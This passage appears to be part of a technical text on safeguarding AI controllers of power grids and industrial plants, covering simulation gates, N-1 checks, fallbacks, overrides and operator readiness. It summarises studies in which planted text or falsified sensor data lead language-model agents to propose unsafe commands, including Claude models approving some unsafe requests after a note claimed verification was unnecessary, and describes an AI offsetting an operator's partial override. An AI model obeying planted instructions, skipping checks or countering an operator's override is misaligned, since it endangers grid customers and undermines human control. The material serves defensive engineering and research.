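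A request to open a heavily loaded line may cause a blackout even if it names a real line and every field is filled in. A gate that checks commands therefore also needs to simulate their effects.

### N-1 security

The simulation has to account for lines failing without warning. When a line fails, its power shifts to the remaining lines, which may overload and disconnect in turn. A grid is N-1 secure if it stays within its limits after the loss of any single component, such as a line or a generator. Transmission operators typically work to this standard, according to *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025).

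The following case is an illustration with invented figures. Lines A, B and C carry 240 MW from a group of power stations to a city. A and B are rated at 200 MW each and C at 150 MW. In the simplest kind of power-flow calculation, called DC power flow,

flow on a line = δ / *x*

where *x* is the line's reactance, its opposition to alternating current, and δ is the difference in voltage angle between its two ends. All three lines connect the same two points, so δ is the same for each. If *x* is 1 for A and B and 2 for C, then

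δ/1 + δ/1 + δ/2 = 240

which gives δ = 96. A and B carry 96 MW each, and C carries 48 MW. The AI now proposes opening C.

| Situation | Flow on A | Flow on B | Flow on C | Within ratings? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All lines in service | 96 MW | 96 MW | 48 MW | Yes |
| A fails | – | 160 MW | 80 MW | Yes |
| AI opens C | 120 MW | 120 MW | – | Yes |
| AI opens C, then A fails | – | 240 MW | – | No |

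A gate that simulates only the command would release it, because each remaining line would carry 120 MW, far below its 200 MW limit. But the command would remove the city's ability to keep its supply after losing any one line. If A failed, B would be overloaded by 20%, and if B then disconnected, the city would lose power. An N-1 gate simulates the command and then the loss of each remaining line in turn, so it finds the overload and blocks the command. The same calculation shows that the command would be acceptable if the power stations first reduced their output to 200 MW, because either remaining line could then carry all of it.

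The N-1 test slows the gate because each command needs one simulation for every component that could fail. Software can also use the same calculation to choose commands. *Managing power grids through topology actions* (2023) simulates switching actions together with line failures and prioritizes actions that keep the highest line loading low after a failure.

### TwinGridShield

*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) presents a gate for language-model agents that follows the five steps but has no N-1 test. Such a gate is needed because, of the five earlier language-model systems for grids that Rafy compares, four can execute actions and none is reported to check each action's physical effect against fixed rules before sending it.

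The test grid was the IEEE 14-bus system, a standard small network with 14 connection points, five generators and 20 branches (lines and transformers). Its data contain no suitable line ratings, so Rafy set each rating at 1.35 times the normal flow or 25 MW, whichever was larger. In each of 1,000 trials, a program proposed one command, and four kinds of check determined whether it was released. In half of the trials, Rafy assumed that someone had manipulated the text the agent reads.

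| Check before release | Unsafe commands released in 500 manipulated trials | Delay in 95% of cases, at most |
|---|---|---|
| None | 421 | 0.31 ms |
| Command form only | 421 | 0.48 ms |
| Filter for suspicious text | 210 | 0.41 ms |
| Full gate with simulation | 0 | 0.44 ms |

None of the checks refused a safe command. The format check stopped nothing, because every unsafe command was correctly formed. The text filter caught some wordings and missed others. The full gate tests only what a command would do to the grid, so wording doesn't affect the result. Over 1,000 trials it refused 461 commands, half of them line openings. Most would have overloaded a line, and 66 would have cut off part of the grid.

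The zero is weak evidence that the gate works. No language model took part, and the 421 unsafe proposals came from a random generator that Rafy set to pick an unsafe command 84% of the time under manipulation. Rafy also used the same grid model to label commands as safe or unsafe and to run the gate, so the gate's decisions could hardly differ from the labels unless the code had a bug. Rafy acknowledges this and treats a second experiment as more important.

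That experiment varied the simulated real grid without updating the gate's model of it. When the real line ratings were 5% lower than in the model, the gate released 10% of the unsafe commands, and when they were 20% lower, it released 30%. Errors of up to 20% in the measured loads had less effect, with 5.6% of unsafe commands released, because a reading that is too high at one point partly cancels one that is too low at another. A utility could test commands against 80% of each rating, but the gate would then refuse many harmless ones. Improving the accuracy of the ratings is a better investment here than improving the agent.

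### Shields and the power-network competitions

In reinforcement learning, a gate around a learned agent is called a shield. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) describes a shield as replacing unsafe actions with safe ones and leaving other actions unchanged, both while the agent learns and after it goes into service. For example, a shield might replace a command that would completely drain a battery. The drawback is that the designer has to know the system and its limits in detail to tell safe actions from unsafe ones.

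Much of the evidence on combining learned agents with simulation comes from Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of competitions that RTE launched in 2019. An agent operates a simulated grid in five-minute steps, mainly by switching lines and rearranging connections inside substations. A line that stays overloaded too long disconnects automatically, and the run ends if any customers lose power. The agent can simulate an action on the current state before choosing it, but it cannot see future demand or failures.

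*Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) analyses one of the challenge's 2020 rounds, which had two tracks with 24 test weeks each. On one track, an opponent kept disconnecting heavily loaded lines. On the other, agents faced mixes of renewable and conventional power that they had not seen in training. Agents could choose from more than 70,000 discrete actions. An agent that did nothing scored 0, and one that survived every week scored at least 80.

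A team from the Chinese technology company Baidu won both tracks with a learned agent, scoring 59 and 51. The ten best teams on each track, including every team with a learned agent, simulated actions before choosing one. The runner-up on the second track used no machine learning. Its program simulated a list of 200 useful switching actions and scored 49, two points behind Baidu. Nine of the 24 weeks on the first track and seven on the second remained unfinished. Some of those weeks may have been impossible to survive, but no control room could accept that record from an autonomous controller.

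Later rounds followed a similar pattern. The best agent of 2021, described in *Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021), used a neural network to predict the effect of up to four actions in a row and then simulated the most promising sequences. If none relieved the overload, it raised an alarm for a human operator. In 2022, as van der Sar and colleagues report, the winner combined learning with a search through possible futures, while the teams in second and third place submitted agents that used no learning. The second-placed team had tried reinforcement learning but could not get it to beat the team's own brute-force search. The 2023 winner again used a learned agent, trained partly on N-1 cases, and added a conventional optimiser for generator output.

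Learning seems to help the agents guess which of the thousands of possible actions are worth simulating, and the simulation then catches many of the bad guesses. This supports using an AI to propose actions and a simulation to accept or reject them, but the competitions were easier than running a real grid. Their rules did not require N-1 security, and the agents checked actions in the same software that ran the test grid, so their model was never badly wrong.

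*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* measured a shield's effect on the competition software. After a forced line outage on a small grid, a learned agent lasted an average of 50 of 200 steps without a shield and 158 with one. A version that chose among a few higher-level goals lasted all 200, and its shield intervened about once every four runs, compared with 24 times per run for the simpler agent. This evidence is thin because each result comes from about 20 runs, the preprint still contains a drafting note about its figures, and on a larger grid the agent without a shield survived just as long.

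### When refusing is unsafe, and what the simulation misses

In the same outage tests, lines controlled by the simpler agent reached an average peak of 114% of their rating even with the shield. The shield replaced refused commands with no action, which cannot remove an existing overload.

A strict gate can even make this worse. Suppose a line is at 130% of its rating and the AI proposes a switch that would bring it down to 105%. The result is still outside the limits, so a gate with Rafy's release rule would block the command and leave the line at 130%. The permit should let the gate release a command that reduces an existing violation and causes no new one. This relaxes the rule, so people have to agree on it beforehand, as grid operators do with their penalty rankings.

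Two commands can also be unsafe together even though each passes the check on its own. In the three-line example, one agent may propose opening line A while another proposes opening line C. If a gate without an N-1 test checks each command against the same copy of the grid, both pass, and line B is left carrying 240 MW. The gate must handle one command at a time and update its copy after each.

A harder problem is that these simulations calculate a steady state, meaning the flows after the grid has settled, and assume that it does settle. When C opens in the example, A and B still carry 96 MW each for a moment, because heavy generator rotors cannot change their angle instantly. The power stations are then producing 48 MW more than the lines take away. This surplus speeds up the generators, and δ grows past its new steady value. Without damping, A and B would reach 144 MW each before falling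 back, although the calculation shows only 120 MW each.

A swing of that size is harmless here. If the lines were already near their transfer limit, the generators could fall out of step with the rest of the grid, or a relay could mistake the swing for a short circuit and open another line. DC power flow also leaves out voltage, so a command can pass the test and still cause a voltage collapse. None of the gates described here simulates the first few seconds after a command. For a switching action planned an hour ahead, there is time to run a slower dynamic simulation. For urgent commands, engineers could run the dynamic studies in advance and limit the closed list to openings that passed.

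### When the AI and the gate share their evidence

Both the agent and the gate need data on the present state of the grid, and they usually get it from the same state estimate. This is a best guess of the voltages and flows across the grid, calculated from a limited number of measurements. If the estimate is wrong, both rely on the same wrong data, as they would with a shared faulty sensor.

Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, measured how often such a gate makes wrong decisions on a simulated local network with 26 solar installations. The operator limits how much power the installations may export, because too much pushes the voltage above 105% of its nominal value. The gate approved or refused requests to raise the limit for a few installations at a time. Xia kept a hidden "true" grid separate from the operator's model, so the gate could approve requests that were actually unsafe.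 With data that had not been falsified, the gate approved 3% of the unsafe requests and refused 3% of the safe ones.

When a simulated attacker then falsified the data from the solar installations, the gate approved 95% of the unsafe requests, even though it also ran the standard tests for bad data. With a safety margin of one percentage point, the gate still approved 22% of the unsafe requests and refused every safe one. The safe requests were all close to the limit by design. Reading the same data source a second time hardly helped, because the attacker could falsify the second reading too.

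Xia added readings from smart meters, which the attacker did not control. In an invented example, the estimate puts a house at 103.0% of nominal voltage and the model predicts that the request will add 1.5 points, for a total of 104.5%, which passes. But the meter at the house reads 104.2%, which raises the total to 105.7%, so the gate refuses the request. With four meter readings and a small trial step before the full change, the gate approved only 3.1% of the unsafe requests but also refused 22% of the safe ones.

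The readings helped less when Xia blended them into the state estimate instead of checking requests against them directly, because the false data largely outweighed them. With both methods tuned to the same rate of false refusals, the blended version approved 32% of unsafe requests and the direct check approved 8%. The direct check approved 20% when attackers knew how it worked and adapted to it. Honest mistakes in the records were also hard to catch. When the records listed a solar installation on the wrong one of the three conductors, the ordinary gate approved 42% of unsafe requests and the improved one 12%. The meters are less independent in this case because their locations come from the same faulty records.

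Xia studied one agent and one gate, but the argument also counts against a panel of AI reviewers that all read the same false estimate. Xia cites a classic experiment in which separately written programs failed together more often than chance would predict, so having different people build the reviewers does not guarantee independence. As with protection layers, another reviewer is worth adding if it has a measurement that the others lack.

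Xia also tested language models as the agent, using three versions of Anthropic's Claude. The models could read the meters but did not have to. Under attack, they usually read them, and none approved an unsafe request in full. After a planted note said that no verification was necessary, two of the three models approved a few. A gate outside the agent blocked these. When Xia offered two of the models the gate as an optional tool, they used it in at least 93% of cases. Making it compulsory did not reduce violations further, because nearly all that remained were violations the gate had failed to catch. A compulsory gate is still worth having in case a model skips the check, but beyond that, safety depends on the evidence the gate uses.

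These results come from one simulated network in steady state. Smart-meter readings also take minutes to arrive after they are requested, which is acceptable for an export limit but far too slow for a breaker that has to open within seconds. For such urgent commands, the second source must already be sending data to the gate. It could be, for example, a set of separate instruments at each end of the line.

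## Falling back and letting people take over

When the AI program crashes or a check keeps blocking its commands, something else has to control the equipment. The right fallback depends on whether the process has a state in which it can safely wait.

### What counts as a safe state

IEC 61511 defines a safe state as the "state of the process when safety is achieved", as quoted in Instrumentation Tools' *What is Safe state?*, and leaves the engineer to work out what that state is. For the tank, closing the inlet may be enough. A reactor whose contents give off heat needs its cooling pumps to keep running, so switching everything off would be dangerous. Instrumentation Tools adds that some processes are safe only while they run, and that others have to pass through several states before reaching the safe one.

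Most plants can shut down, but shutting down does not automatically make them safe. In October 2002, a distillation column at First Chemical in Mississippi exploded five weeks after the company took it out of service. The column still held about 1,200 gallons of a raw material for dyes, and steam leaking through manual valves heated the material until it decomposed. The *Safety Digest* from the CSB, the US board that investigates chemical accidents, describes this case and two others that happened around a shutdown or start-up.

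Every shutdown also leads to another start-up. The CSB cites an industry estimate that process safety incidents are five times as frequent during start-up as in normal operation, although the figures behind it date from 1992. Many plants have to be started up under manual control, and according to AIChE's *Process Safety Beacon* (2005), a continuous plant may start up too rarely for its staff to know the steps well. If an AI controller shuts the plant down at every fault, such as a lost network connection, operators must then carry out a risky start-up that they may have had little chance to practice.

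A grid has no comparable safe state. It is safe only while it runs within its limits, and restarting it is slow and uncertain. After the blackout of 28 April 2025, parts of Spain had no power for up to 16 hours, and several attempts to restart regions from their own power stations failed, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. Load shedding or disconnecting a microgrid can at best save part of the grid. A single battery can usually stop without harm, but if 200 batteries of 10 MW each lose the same cloud service and stop, the grid loses 2,000 MW at once.

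### Four ways to fall back

| Fallback | Suitable when | Wrong when |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the last value | The process is steady and the fault is likely to be short | The last command was harmful, or conditions are changing |
| Return to a conventional controller | Its sensors work and engineers have kept its tuning up to date | It shares the fault, or the AI has taken the process where it cannot cope |
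| Follow a fixed schedule | The connection is lost and the day is an ordinary one | An outage or unusual weather has made the schedule obsolete |
| Shut down | The process has a safe idle state and a practised way to reach it | Other people or equipment depend on its output |

Holding the last value is the easiest fallback to build, but how well it works depends on when the AI fails. In the tank from the section on continuous setpoints, every five minutes the inflow adds 6 percentage points and the outlet removes 1 point for every 10% that its valve is open. Suppose the AI stops when the level is 80%. If the valve is at 60%, the level stays there until the inflow changes. If the valve is at 10%, the tank reaches its 90% limit in ten minutes. Holding a setpoint is less risky than holding a valve opening, because the PID controller still reacts to the level.

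A conventional controller is usually the best fallback, and the chillers that Luo and colleagues tested worked this way. It needs room to work, though. Suppose the AI keeps the pressure in a column within 1% of its target, while the old PID loops let it swing by 3%. With the target 2% below the level that triggers an emergency shutdown, the column runs well until the PID loops take over, and then it trips. The operating envelope has to leave enough margin for the less capable controller, which gives up some of the gain from using AI. (The percentages are invented.)

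A battery that has lost its connection can follow a fixed schedule, such as charging overnight and discharging from six to nine in the evening. This is sensible because its owner can choose the schedule with the grid operator beforehand. But a fixed setting can stay in place after conditions change, as it did in the Iberian blackout. The French and Spanish operators can calm oscillations by switching a direct-current link between their countries to a fixed power flow, which Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish transmission operator, calls highly effective. On the day of the blackout, the link was still exporting a constant amount of power from Spain in the final seconds, while Spain was losing generators.

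One plant may need several of these fallbacks. A battery could hold its setpoint for the first minute after a lost message, then switch to its schedule, and stop only if its own measurements show a fault. Someone has to decide the order in advance and test each step.

### Noticing that the AI has failed

The simplest failure to detect is a loss of signal from the AI program. The program sends a regular signal, called a heartbeat, and a separate timer triggers the fallback if the heartbeat stops. The 2003 edition of the IEC standard describes such a timer, called a watchdog, which can switch off a group of outputs if the software stops resetting it. The program should reset the timer only after reading new data and completing a calculation. Otherwise a small routine can keep sending heartbeats while the part that computes the commands has frozen.

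On the tank, a watchdog that waits two minutes also lowers the switching level from 82.5% to 79.5%. A shorter wait causes more false alarms when the network is merely slow.

Old data are harder to notice, because the program still runs and its commands look normal. A time stamp on each reading catches a broken connection but not a frozen sensor that keeps sending the same number with a new time. Real measurements fluctuate a little, so the sensor may be frozen if the level stays at exactly 80.00% for ten minutes while liquid flows in and out. Comparing the level with the flows also helps. If inflow adds 6 percentage points and outflow removes 1, the reading should rise by 5.

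The AI can also receive accurate data that are unlike anything in its training. Checking each input against its usual range catches some of these cases and misses unusual combinations. A common remedy is to measure how far the combination lies from the training data. For two inputs, with *z*₁ and *z*₂ the number of standard deviations by which each differs from its average and ρ the correlation between them, the squared distance is

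*d*² = (*z*₁² − 2ρ·*z*₁·*z*₂ + *z*₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

In the tank, a high inflow normally goes with a wide-open outlet, so suppose ρ is 0.9. If both are two standard deviations above average, *d*² is 4.2. If the inflow is two above and the valve opening two below, *d*² is 80, although each value is ordinary on its own. If the data are normally distributed, only 1% of the training examples would exceed 9.2, so 9.2 could be the threshold. The test cannot detect a bad response to familiar inputs, and it will reject some unfamiliar inputs that are harmless, such as a record hot day that the controller would have handled well.

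Frequent corrections by the run-time check are another warning sign. Suppose the AI issues a command every minute and the check normally changes 2% of them, or about one an hour. If corrections occurred at random, six or more in one hour would happen about once a month, so triggering the fallback at six would cause few false alarms on a steady process. But real corrections tend to cluster, so engineers should set the threshold from recorded data.

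These signals don't all need the same response. The controller must fall back after a missed heartbeat, but an unfamiliar input may justify only narrower limits or a return to advisory mode while an operator looks at the data.

### Transfer without a jump

A fallback controller that has been idle can do harm when it takes over. On the tank from the first section, the AI holds the valve at 63% and the level is 0.1 metres above its setpoint. The PID controller's normal opening is 50%, and its proportional term adds 50 × 0.1 = 5 points. If its integral term still holds −10 points from last week, the controller sets the valve to 45%, closing it by 18 points at once.

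Engineers avoid this with bumpless transfer. While the AI is in control, the PID controller keeps recalculating its integral term so that its own output matches the real valve position:

integral term = actual opening − normal opening − Kp · *e*

Here that is 63 − 50 − 5 = 8 points. If the AI stops, the PID controller starts from 50 + 5 + 8 = 63% and moves gradually from there. Setpoints also need to change gradually. If a battery is discharging at 40 MW and its default output is zero, it should take ten minutes to reach zero at a limit of 4 MW per minute.

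A smooth transfer is wrong when the AI's last command is the problem. Suppose a faulty AI has closed the valve to 10% and the level is 0.3 metres too high. Bumpless transfer sets the PID controller's integral term to −55 points, so the controller starts at 10%, and the integral term at first opens the valve by only 1.5 points a minute. If the integral term were reset to zero instead, the controller would open the valve to 65% at once. The system therefore needs a smooth transfer for lost connections and planned changes, and an immediate one for when the process is near a limit.

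### Giving control back to the AI

If the AI regains control as soon as a fault clears, control can pass back and forth every few minutes, and each transfer disturbs the process. The usual fix is to make the condition for giving control back to the AI stricter than the condition for taking it away. For example, the trusted controller on the tank might take over when the level reaches 82.5% and give control back only after the level has stayed below 75% for twenty minutes.

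The AI should spend that time in shadow mode, computing commands that are not carried out. If it proposes opening a valve to 20% while the fallback controller is holding the level steady with the valve at 60%, the AI either still has a problem or is missing information. Some learned controllers keep a memory of recent events, which must include what the fallback controller and the operators did in the meantime. Before the AI takes control again, the permit's conditions on data, process state and model version should all hold.

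After a short, understood fault such as a lost connection, the system can return control to the AI automatically, just as it can restore approved limits. After an unexplained fault, an engineer should find the cause first, and a hand-operated switch like the one on the chillers can keep the AI from resuming control until then. A daily limit on automatic returns is also useful, because a fault that keeps recurring is not fully understood, even if it clears itself each time.

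### An override that works

An override has to work even if the AI, its server or its network has failed. A stop button on the AI's own screen might just send a request to the program that has frozen. The override switch should act in the local control system or on the equipment, where it cuts off the AI's commands and starts the fallback.

The operator needs to be able to take some equipment away from the AI without stopping it entirely. Taking over one valve disrupts less than a full stop, which makes an operator more willing to act early. But the AI can cancel out the operator's change through equipment it still controls, and this is easy to miss. Suppose an operator takes over one battery and lowers its output by 20 MW to relieve a line, while the AI still controls a second battery beside the same line and has a target for their total output. The AI raises the second battery's output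 by 20 MW to meet the target, and the line is as heavily loaded as before. A partial stop should cover all the equipment that affects the limit in question, or at least make the AI drop the shared target.

The display should show, for each piece of equipment, whether the AI, the fallback controller or a person is in control, along with any command still on its way. Otherwise two people may each think the other is controlling the valve, or an operator may enter a value that the AI overwrites a minute later. CSB warns that operators can have conflicting ideas of a unit's state during abnormal conditions and recommends communication through several channels, with feedback. Voice systems can also fail, as they did at distribution companies and generators in the Iberian blackout. The investigators recommended at least 24 hours of voice communication that does not depend on public networks.

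Operators also need to know that they won't be punished for using the override if the alarm turns out to be false. Suppose an unnecessary stop costs €5,000 in lost production and failing to stop a real fault causes €1 million in damage. Stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real fault is above 1 in 200. An operator who stops the AI at exactly that threshold will stop it unnecessarily 199 times out of 200, so a manager who judges each stop by its outcome will punish good decisions.

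### A time budget

An override protects a system only if a person has enough time to use it. In *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025), power-grid, railway and air-traffic specialists describe how to calculate the last time to decide. For every decision, it is the deadline minus the time the action needs to take effect.

In this example, which uses invented figures, a power line rated at 400 MW carries 410 MW after the AI sends a wrong command to the battery beside it. The line can carry this load for 15 minutes before it overheats and a relay disconnects it.

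| Step | Time needed | Finished after |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the overload | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Find the cause and choose a response | 6 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Lower the battery by 20 MW at 4 MW per minute | 5 minutes | 13 minutes |

The operator has 15 − 5 = 10 minutes from the start of the overload to decide. The override is a barrier here because the operator decides after 8 minutes, with two minutes to spare, and the battery's reduction takes 12 MW off the line, leaving 398 MW.

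The two-minute margin may be too small. If takeover times are normally distributed with an average of 13 minutes and a standard deviation of 2 minutes, about 16% will take longer than 15 minutes. Slowness alone would then cause more failures than the 1 in 10 that HSE assumes for operators. The 13 minutes should therefore be a time operators rarely exceed in drills. The plant could also let an operator move the battery faster than the AI is allowed to. At 10 MW per minute, the action would take 2 minutes instead of 5, which saves more time than most training could.

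Members of the standards committee have long argued over whether an alarm that prompts an operator to press a button counts as a safety instrumented function, even when the operator has enough time to respond. Marszal says in an episode of the Kenexis podcast that it does not, because there is no automatic loop.

If an event lasts only seconds, it will be over before the operator can detect it, so the operator's override cannot count as a barrier, however good the display is. Either an automatic system has to respond, or the AI must not have the authority to cause such an event.

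### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

The blackout in Spain and Portugal shows the actual time scales of this kind of failure. The final report, by 49 experts from European grid operators and regulators, traces the collapse to high voltage that made generators disconnect one after another. The investigation did not examine AI control.

Voltage depends on reactive power, a back-and-forth flow of energy that equipment can supply or absorb. Voltage rises when equipment absorbs too little of it. Every generator that disconnected in Spain had been absorbing some, so each disconnection raised the voltage further and caused the next one. Power Magazine and *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a set of slides from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, describe this sequence.

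| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From about 9:00 | Voltages vary more and more |
| 12:03 to 12:22 | Two episodes of oscillation; the measures against them also raise the voltage |
| 12:32:00 | Voltages begin to rise at many points |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer trips near Granada, and 355 MW of generation is lost |
| 12:33:16 to 12:33:18 | A further 1,655 MW disconnects |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
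| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |

Operators had 57 seconds between the start of the rise and the first large loss, and another 22 seconds before the two countries began to fall out of step. The 13-minute takeover in the illustration would have ended long after the blackout. The order of some events is uncertain because many recordings were missing or had inaccurate timestamps, as WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal'* (2026) points out. This does not affect the overall time scale.

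Spain had shunt reactors that could have helped. These large coils lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power, and operators switched them by hand. At 12:32, about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected. Operators had disconnected some of the rest minutes earlier, when the oscillations made the voltage dip, and did not have time to decide to reconnect them and then do so. The panel's simulations indicate that larger reactive power margins could have prevented the cascade.

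Automatic systems failed too, since a fast response does not help if it is meant for another kind of fault. Load shedding worked as designed in both countries but could not stop the collapse, because its designers had mainly prepared for a shortage of generation.

Switching the reactors automatically is the obvious remedy, and Power Magazine lists it among the panel's recommendations. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) is more cautious, reporting that existing approaches need detailed analysis and that a common European approach may follow. Neither version calls for AI. A fixed rule that connects a reactor when the voltage stays too high for several seconds would act within the 57 seconds. Engineers would have to choose the delay carefully, since a rule that reacts to every oscillation would keep connecting and disconnecting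 the reactors.

People could have done more in the hours before 12:32. Voltages had been unsettled since the morning, which left time to bring in more equipment to control them. But that decision depended on knowing how far the reactive power from generators fell short of what the grid needed, and according to pv magazine, operators could not see this in real time. Euronews (2026) reports that nobody identified a risk even as voltages approached critical levels. Red Eléctrica replied that it "did not fail" and that the report shows no conduct on its part that could have caused the blackout.

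### What happens to people who mostly watch

The time budget is realistic only if the operator is paying attention and knows what to do. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why automation makes both less likely. Designers automate what they can and leave people the rest, including taking over when the automation fails. Taking over needs more skill than routine control because something has usually gone wrong, but the operator now gets less practice. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants used to arrive up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process, which an operator taking over from a failed controller doesn't have time to do.

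She also warned that automatic control can hide a developing fault. If the tank's outlet slowly clogs, the controller opens the valve a little wider each day and the level stays on target. The operator finds out when the valve is fully open and the level starts to rise. A PID controller does this too, but an AI that can compensate with several valves and pumps at once may hide the fault for longer. The display should therefore show how much further the controller can adjust, as well as whether the level is right.

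Most measurements of this problem come from laboratories and flight simulators, and none of the experiments described here took place in a working grid or plant control room. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced 'Complacency'* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had volunteers do two flying tasks by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and sometimes missed a fault. The volunteers noticed about four fifths of the misses when the system's reliability kept changing, but only about a third when it stayed constant, which is closer to the case of a controller that works steadily for months.

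In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012), Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch tested automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice without enough checking. Engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system with the help of a program that diagnosed faults. When the program gave a wrong diagnosis, some students followed it, including some who had looked at the readings that contradicted it. Showing operators the correct readings is evidently not enough to keep them from following wrong advice.

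Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues combined 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014). More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but it made people worse at taking over after a failure. The harm was most likely when automation moved from analysing information, as a forecasting tool does, to choosing actions, as the controllers discussed here do.

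People who rely on automation lose some skills more than others. Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots could still handle the aircraft reasonably well, though they were a little rusty. They had more trouble with the thinking that automation normally did for them, such as keeping track of their position and recognising an instrument failure. If this carries over to control rooms, operators may be slow to work out which valve to move, even though they will remember how to move it.

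These experiments used small groups and short sessions. An operator with twenty years' experience may do better than a student, but may do worse during a twelve-hour shift with little to do. It would be unwise to assume in a safety calculation that watching an AI keeps people ready to take over from it.

### Keeping operators able to take over

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or giving them a simulator if that was not practical. Some experimental evidence supports the first idea. In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996), Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy returned an automated task to volunteers for ten minutes in the middle of the experiment. After the automation was turned back on, these volunteers detected more of its failures than those who had never taken over.

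Manual operation is somewhat less efficient and carries its own risks. A plant can schedule manual sessions for quiet periods and first move the process further from its limits, where it is easier to control. If operators cannot control the process by hand even there, the manual override is not a real fallback. Each session also shows whether the switch works and whether the conventional controller's settings are still suitable.

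Operators also need drills, because quiet periods do not prepare them for an emergency. CSB suggests using simulators to train them for abnormal situations during start-up and shutdown. Its account of the 2008 explosion that killed two people at a Bayer pesticide plant in West Virginia shows the risk of poor training. The plant was restarting with an upgraded control system that operators had not been adequately trained to use. After the Iberian blackout, the panel recommended that grid operators and power producers hold regular joint drills and practice restoring the grid together at least every three years.

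Drills for an AI controller should include a plausible but wrong command, not just a crash, which is the easiest failure to recognise. Staff should not know in advance when a drill will happen, and the plant should record how long detection, diagnosis and action each take, because the time budget depends on those figures. Drills cannot cover faults that nobody has thought of. Gazos and colleagues argue that human operators add to safety by improvising in ways that current AI cannot, but improvising requires a good knowledge of the process, which operators gain mostly by running it.

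The operator's other work matters too. Mussi and colleagues want AI systems to keep people engaged by giving them meaningful tasks, some autonomy and prompt feedback, though they concede that real examples are still scarce. For instance, an operator could choose the AI's targets for the next few hours and compare the results with a forecast made beforehand, which would give the operator a reason to follow the process closely.

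The number of controllers each person supervises also needs a limit. If a person must take over within 15 minutes and each takeover takes 13, one operator can take over from only one controller in time. If that operator supervises twenty and a software update breaks three of them together, two will reach the deadline before anyone has taken over. The company can add staff or make the automatic fallback good enough to handle those two. It can also update the controllers one at a time, which costs almost nothing.

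## Explaining the controller's decisions

An operator who sees an AI controller cut a battery's output may have only minutes to decide whether to take over, and knowing why the controller acted would help. The engineer who approves the controller and the investigator who examines it after an accident also need explanations, but different ones.

The approving engineer has weeks to review the controller and wants to know how it will behave in situations that have not happened yet. A single decision is useful to the engineer mainly because it may reveal a general fault in the controller.

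The operator mostly needs facts about the grid. According to Mussi and colleagues, an operator dealing with an overloaded line looks at the state of the grid, the remaining margin and the remedies still available, since some equipment cannot switch again right away. A good explanation connects the controller's command to those facts in a sentence or two. Without one, the operator may soon turn the controller off. In Chemical Processing's *AI Comes to Advanced Process Control*, Brian Ashcraft, an engineer at Dow, says that an operator who sees something and cannot explain it is "obligated to turn it off".

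An investigator needs to know what the controller computed at a particular moment, and can spend months finding out. The plant must have stored the inputs and the model version so that the investigator can rerun the computation.

### Convincing and faithful explanations

An explanation of a controller's decision can be false even when it gives the reason an engineer would have had. Suppose a controller reduces a battery's output because the power price is low, and a line happens to be overloaded at the same time. "The battery reduced its output because the line was overloaded" would sound right to any engineer, but the controller may not respond to the next overload if the price is high.

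Al-Refai and colleagues separate narratives that merely rationalise an outcome from explanations that give testable evidence of why the system acted. An explanation's fidelity is how well it matches the model. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual test, in which researchers remove the inputs that the explanation marks as critical and measure how much worse the controller performs. A large drop suggests high fidelity, and removing the unimportant inputs should make little difference. The test has a weakness, because an engineer can't leave a network's input blank and must substitute another value. The resulting combination of inputs may be unlike anything in the training data, and this unfamiliarity may cause the drop in performance.

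### Feature attribution

This example returns to the battery near the loaded line, with invented figures and no meter error. The line's limit is 380 MW, and it now carries 392 MW. Each megawatt from the battery adds 0.6 MW to the line's flow, and power sells for €60 per megawatt-hour. A learned controller with two inputs, the line's flow and the price, lowers the battery's output by 20 MW, which brings the flow down to 380 MW. To find out how much each input contributed, an engineer also runs the controller with typical values, a flow of 350 MW and a price of €100.

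| Flow | Price | Change in battery output |
|---|---|---|
| 350 MW (typical) | €100 (typical) | 0 MW |
| 392 MW (actual) | €100 (typical) | −6 MW |
| 350 MW (typical) | €60 (actual) | 0 MW |
| 392 MW (actual) | €60 (actual) | −20 MW |

Shapley values, a method from game theory, divide the 20 MW between the inputs. The contribution of input *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! · (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] · [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

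where *n* is the number of inputs, *S* is a set of inputs other than *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the network's output when the inputs in *S* have their actual values and the rest have typical ones. The sum runs over every possible *S*. With two inputs, each term has a weight of one half:

flow: ½ · (−6 − 0) + ½ · (−20 − 0) = −13 MW

price: ½ · (0 − 0) + ½ · (−20 + 6) = −7 MW

The two contributions add up to the full change of −20 MW. The 7 MW attributed to the price should worry the engineer, because the price does not affect how much the line can carry. The table shows that at €100, the controller would lower the battery's output by only 6 MW and leave the line at 388.4 MW, above its limit. Its training reward probably weighed lost revenue against a penalty for overloads. A run-time check could correct the command, but the engineer should not approve this controller.

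Attribution depends heavily on which hours count as typical. If the engineer compares the decision with other hours in which the line also carried 392 MW, the starting point is a cut of 6 MW. The calculation then attributes all of the remaining 14 MW to the price and none to the flow. Both calculations are exact and describe the same decision by the same network.

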